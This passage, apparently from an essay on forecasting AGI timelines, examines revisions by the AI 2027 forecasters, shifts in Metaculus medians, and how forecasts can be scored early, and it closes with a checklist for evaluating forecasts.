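| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, errors in the model and evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model; slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
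| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data; for Kokotajlo, also a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods; dates now assume no slowdown |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

Much of the move to later dates came from changes to the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that the first version had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and that including it added one to two years. The team could have made that correction in 2024, since it didn't depend on anything AI did in 2025.

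Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, list their reasons for moving back. Newer models, and a new version of METR's tests, led them to cut the doubling time of the task horizon from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the task horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone saves

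4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6.3 months,

or roughly a third of his move. He may be right that the old requirement was too high. But anyone who saw only the new date would have put the whole move down to faster progress.

In August the team added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which he took from a METR study as roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives April 2030.

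The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also made every forecast conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the team had already been assuming this, and others hadn't thought much about it. For anyone who had allowed for a slowdown, the new condition makes the dates earlier even without any news about AI. The forecasters still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder is January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's is June 2027 to October 2070.

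### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main new evidence was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The team inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

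How far such a surprise should move a forecaster depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose METR's findings were six times as likely if the speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. A forecaster who started at 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, would then move to odds of 6 to 24, or 20%. To reach 80%, the findings would have to be 96 times as likely. METR's study can hardly be that strong, since it gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up and relies on a guess about how much of it comes from AI. At the bottom of that range, AI's part would be a speed-up of about 1.24, close to the 1.2 that the team uses for May in one of its calculations.

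The team therefore needed a lot of other evidence, or had to stop believing the 4%. Lifland and colleagues say that many factors influenced them, but they also looked for faults in the model and couldn't establish what had gone wrong. Doubting the model was reasonable after such a surprise, but it is less clear that they should have used it again. One of their methods keeps only the model's simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, and gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Those futures were rare in the model, so they may be extreme in other ways too.

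The simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extended the trend in AI's research judgment, another the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation, and another employees' self-reported speed-ups. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they rely heavily on data from one company.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. The sudden revisions look to thezvi like people making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been reporting faster progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said that METR's redacted report "is missing too much". The evidence justified an earlier date, but the public evidence doesn't seem strong enough to make 2027 the most likely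 year.

### Metaculus's changing medians

Metaculus keeps the wording of a question fixed, so a new definition can't explain a change in the median forecast. The change could still come from new participants, because the people forecasting in 2026 are not all the same as those in 2020.

80,000 Hours reports that the median forecast for the "first general AI system" moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. Forecasters had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also get better at messier jobs, such as booking a flight, but they mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the models' improvement also seemed to come from longer thinking time, which is expensive to extend.

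The median then moved back to April 2033 by 26 February 2026 and to September 2032 by 15 March, according to copies kept by Longterm Wiki. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that he recorded an explanation of the longer timelines, but opinion had already turned by the time he published it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. There was real evidence behind each swing, but the crowd probably overreacted at some point, since it moved 28 months one way and then 14 months back.

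The "weakly general AI" question shows how much a median can move without any news. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the early 2020 forecast. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 19 April 2027, with a 25% chance by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. By 30 October, the median had moved back six months to 17 October 2027.

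If the first 25% of the probability was spread evenly over the time to 9 January, about 11% of the total probability fell in September and October. When those months passed without the event, the median should have moved to the old curve's 56% point, around January 2028. The passage of time alone could therefore explain the whole six-month move. The calculation is rough, and some of the near-term probability may have come from participants who hadn't updated old forecasts. Even so, the move isn't evidence that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI.

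### Scoring before the final date

The figure needed to score the productivity forecast will come out in 2037. To test the forecast sooner, the forecaster can choose an indicator now and state how likely it is to appear if the capability event is going to happen on time, and how likely it is to appear if the event isn't.

In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Suppose the success rate has an 80% chance of passing 60% by the end of 2027 if the capability event will happen by 2031, and a 40% chance if it won't. Since the capability event starts with a 50% chance, the overall chance that the success rate passes 60% is also 60%. If the rate passes that level, the chance of the capability event rises to 67%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 25%. The chance of the productivity event becomes about 19% or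 10%, respectively. The indicator forecast gets its own Brier score, which is 0.16 if the rate passes 60% and 0.36 if it doesn't.

The forecaster should choose the indicators before seeing the results. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The same month, Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data on real tasks to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI was falling further behind the scenario. Someone who picked an indicator afterwards could support either view. The data on real tasks are more relevant to a forecast about workplace projects.

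Sarma and colleagues recommend also naming events that would force a complete reassessment, such as AI finishing multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters can also compare events with a detailed scenario. In August, Kokotajlo reasoned that if events continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. These estimates hold only if the later steps slow down by the same factor as the earlier ones.

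Checking the main forecast every year adds less than it seems to, because ten years without the event provide ten scores that all depend on one outcome. It is better to ask the forecaster many short-range questions on different subjects. Redwood Research regretted that Anthropic hadn't made intermediate predictions when it forecast powerful AI by early 2027, because they would have let others judge the claim along the way.

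Whether a Brier score looks good or poor depends on what it is compared with. One useful comparison for short-range forecasts is the score they get when reassigned at random among the milestones. When Levermore did this in his review of the 2016 milestones, the researchers' score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. The researchers evidently knew something about which milestones would come first, although he tried only one random arrangement. But their 0.21 looks unimpressive next to the flat 31% forecast described earlier.

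Short-range accuracy may not reveal much about long-range accuracy. Levermore looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also do so over longer periods, and found none either way. A forecast for 2036 depends largely on which obstacles will end the current trends, and next year's benchmarks don't test that. Good short-range scores therefore only weakly support a forecaster's distant dates, though poor scores are a reason to distrust the forecaster.

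### Checking someone else's forecast

- Could people who disagree about AI still agree on whether the event had happened? After GPT-6 Astra's launch, they couldn't agree on whether AGI had arrived.
- Does the forecast have an as-of date and a calendar deadline? A reader had to correct jessicata for filing Forethought's "decade" under 2035.
- Is the year a median, a most likely year or a conditional date? Newspapers compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with later medians.
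- Does the evidence measure the event itself? Computers beat the world chess champion without gaining general intelligence.
- If the event depends on several steps, are their probabilities conditional on one another? In the worked example, treating them as independent turns 12% into 3.4%.
- Is the range wide enough? Simon's wait for a chess champion was four times as long as he expected, while AI reached 50% on the MATH benchmark in about a quarter of the expected time.
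- How much of the latest revision came from new evidence? A lower requirement supplied about a third of Kokotajlo's move in April 2026.
- Do the supporting methods use separate data? Those in the November 2026 update relied heavily on Anthropic's.
- What does the forecaster predict for next year? Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI had no intermediate predictions to check.
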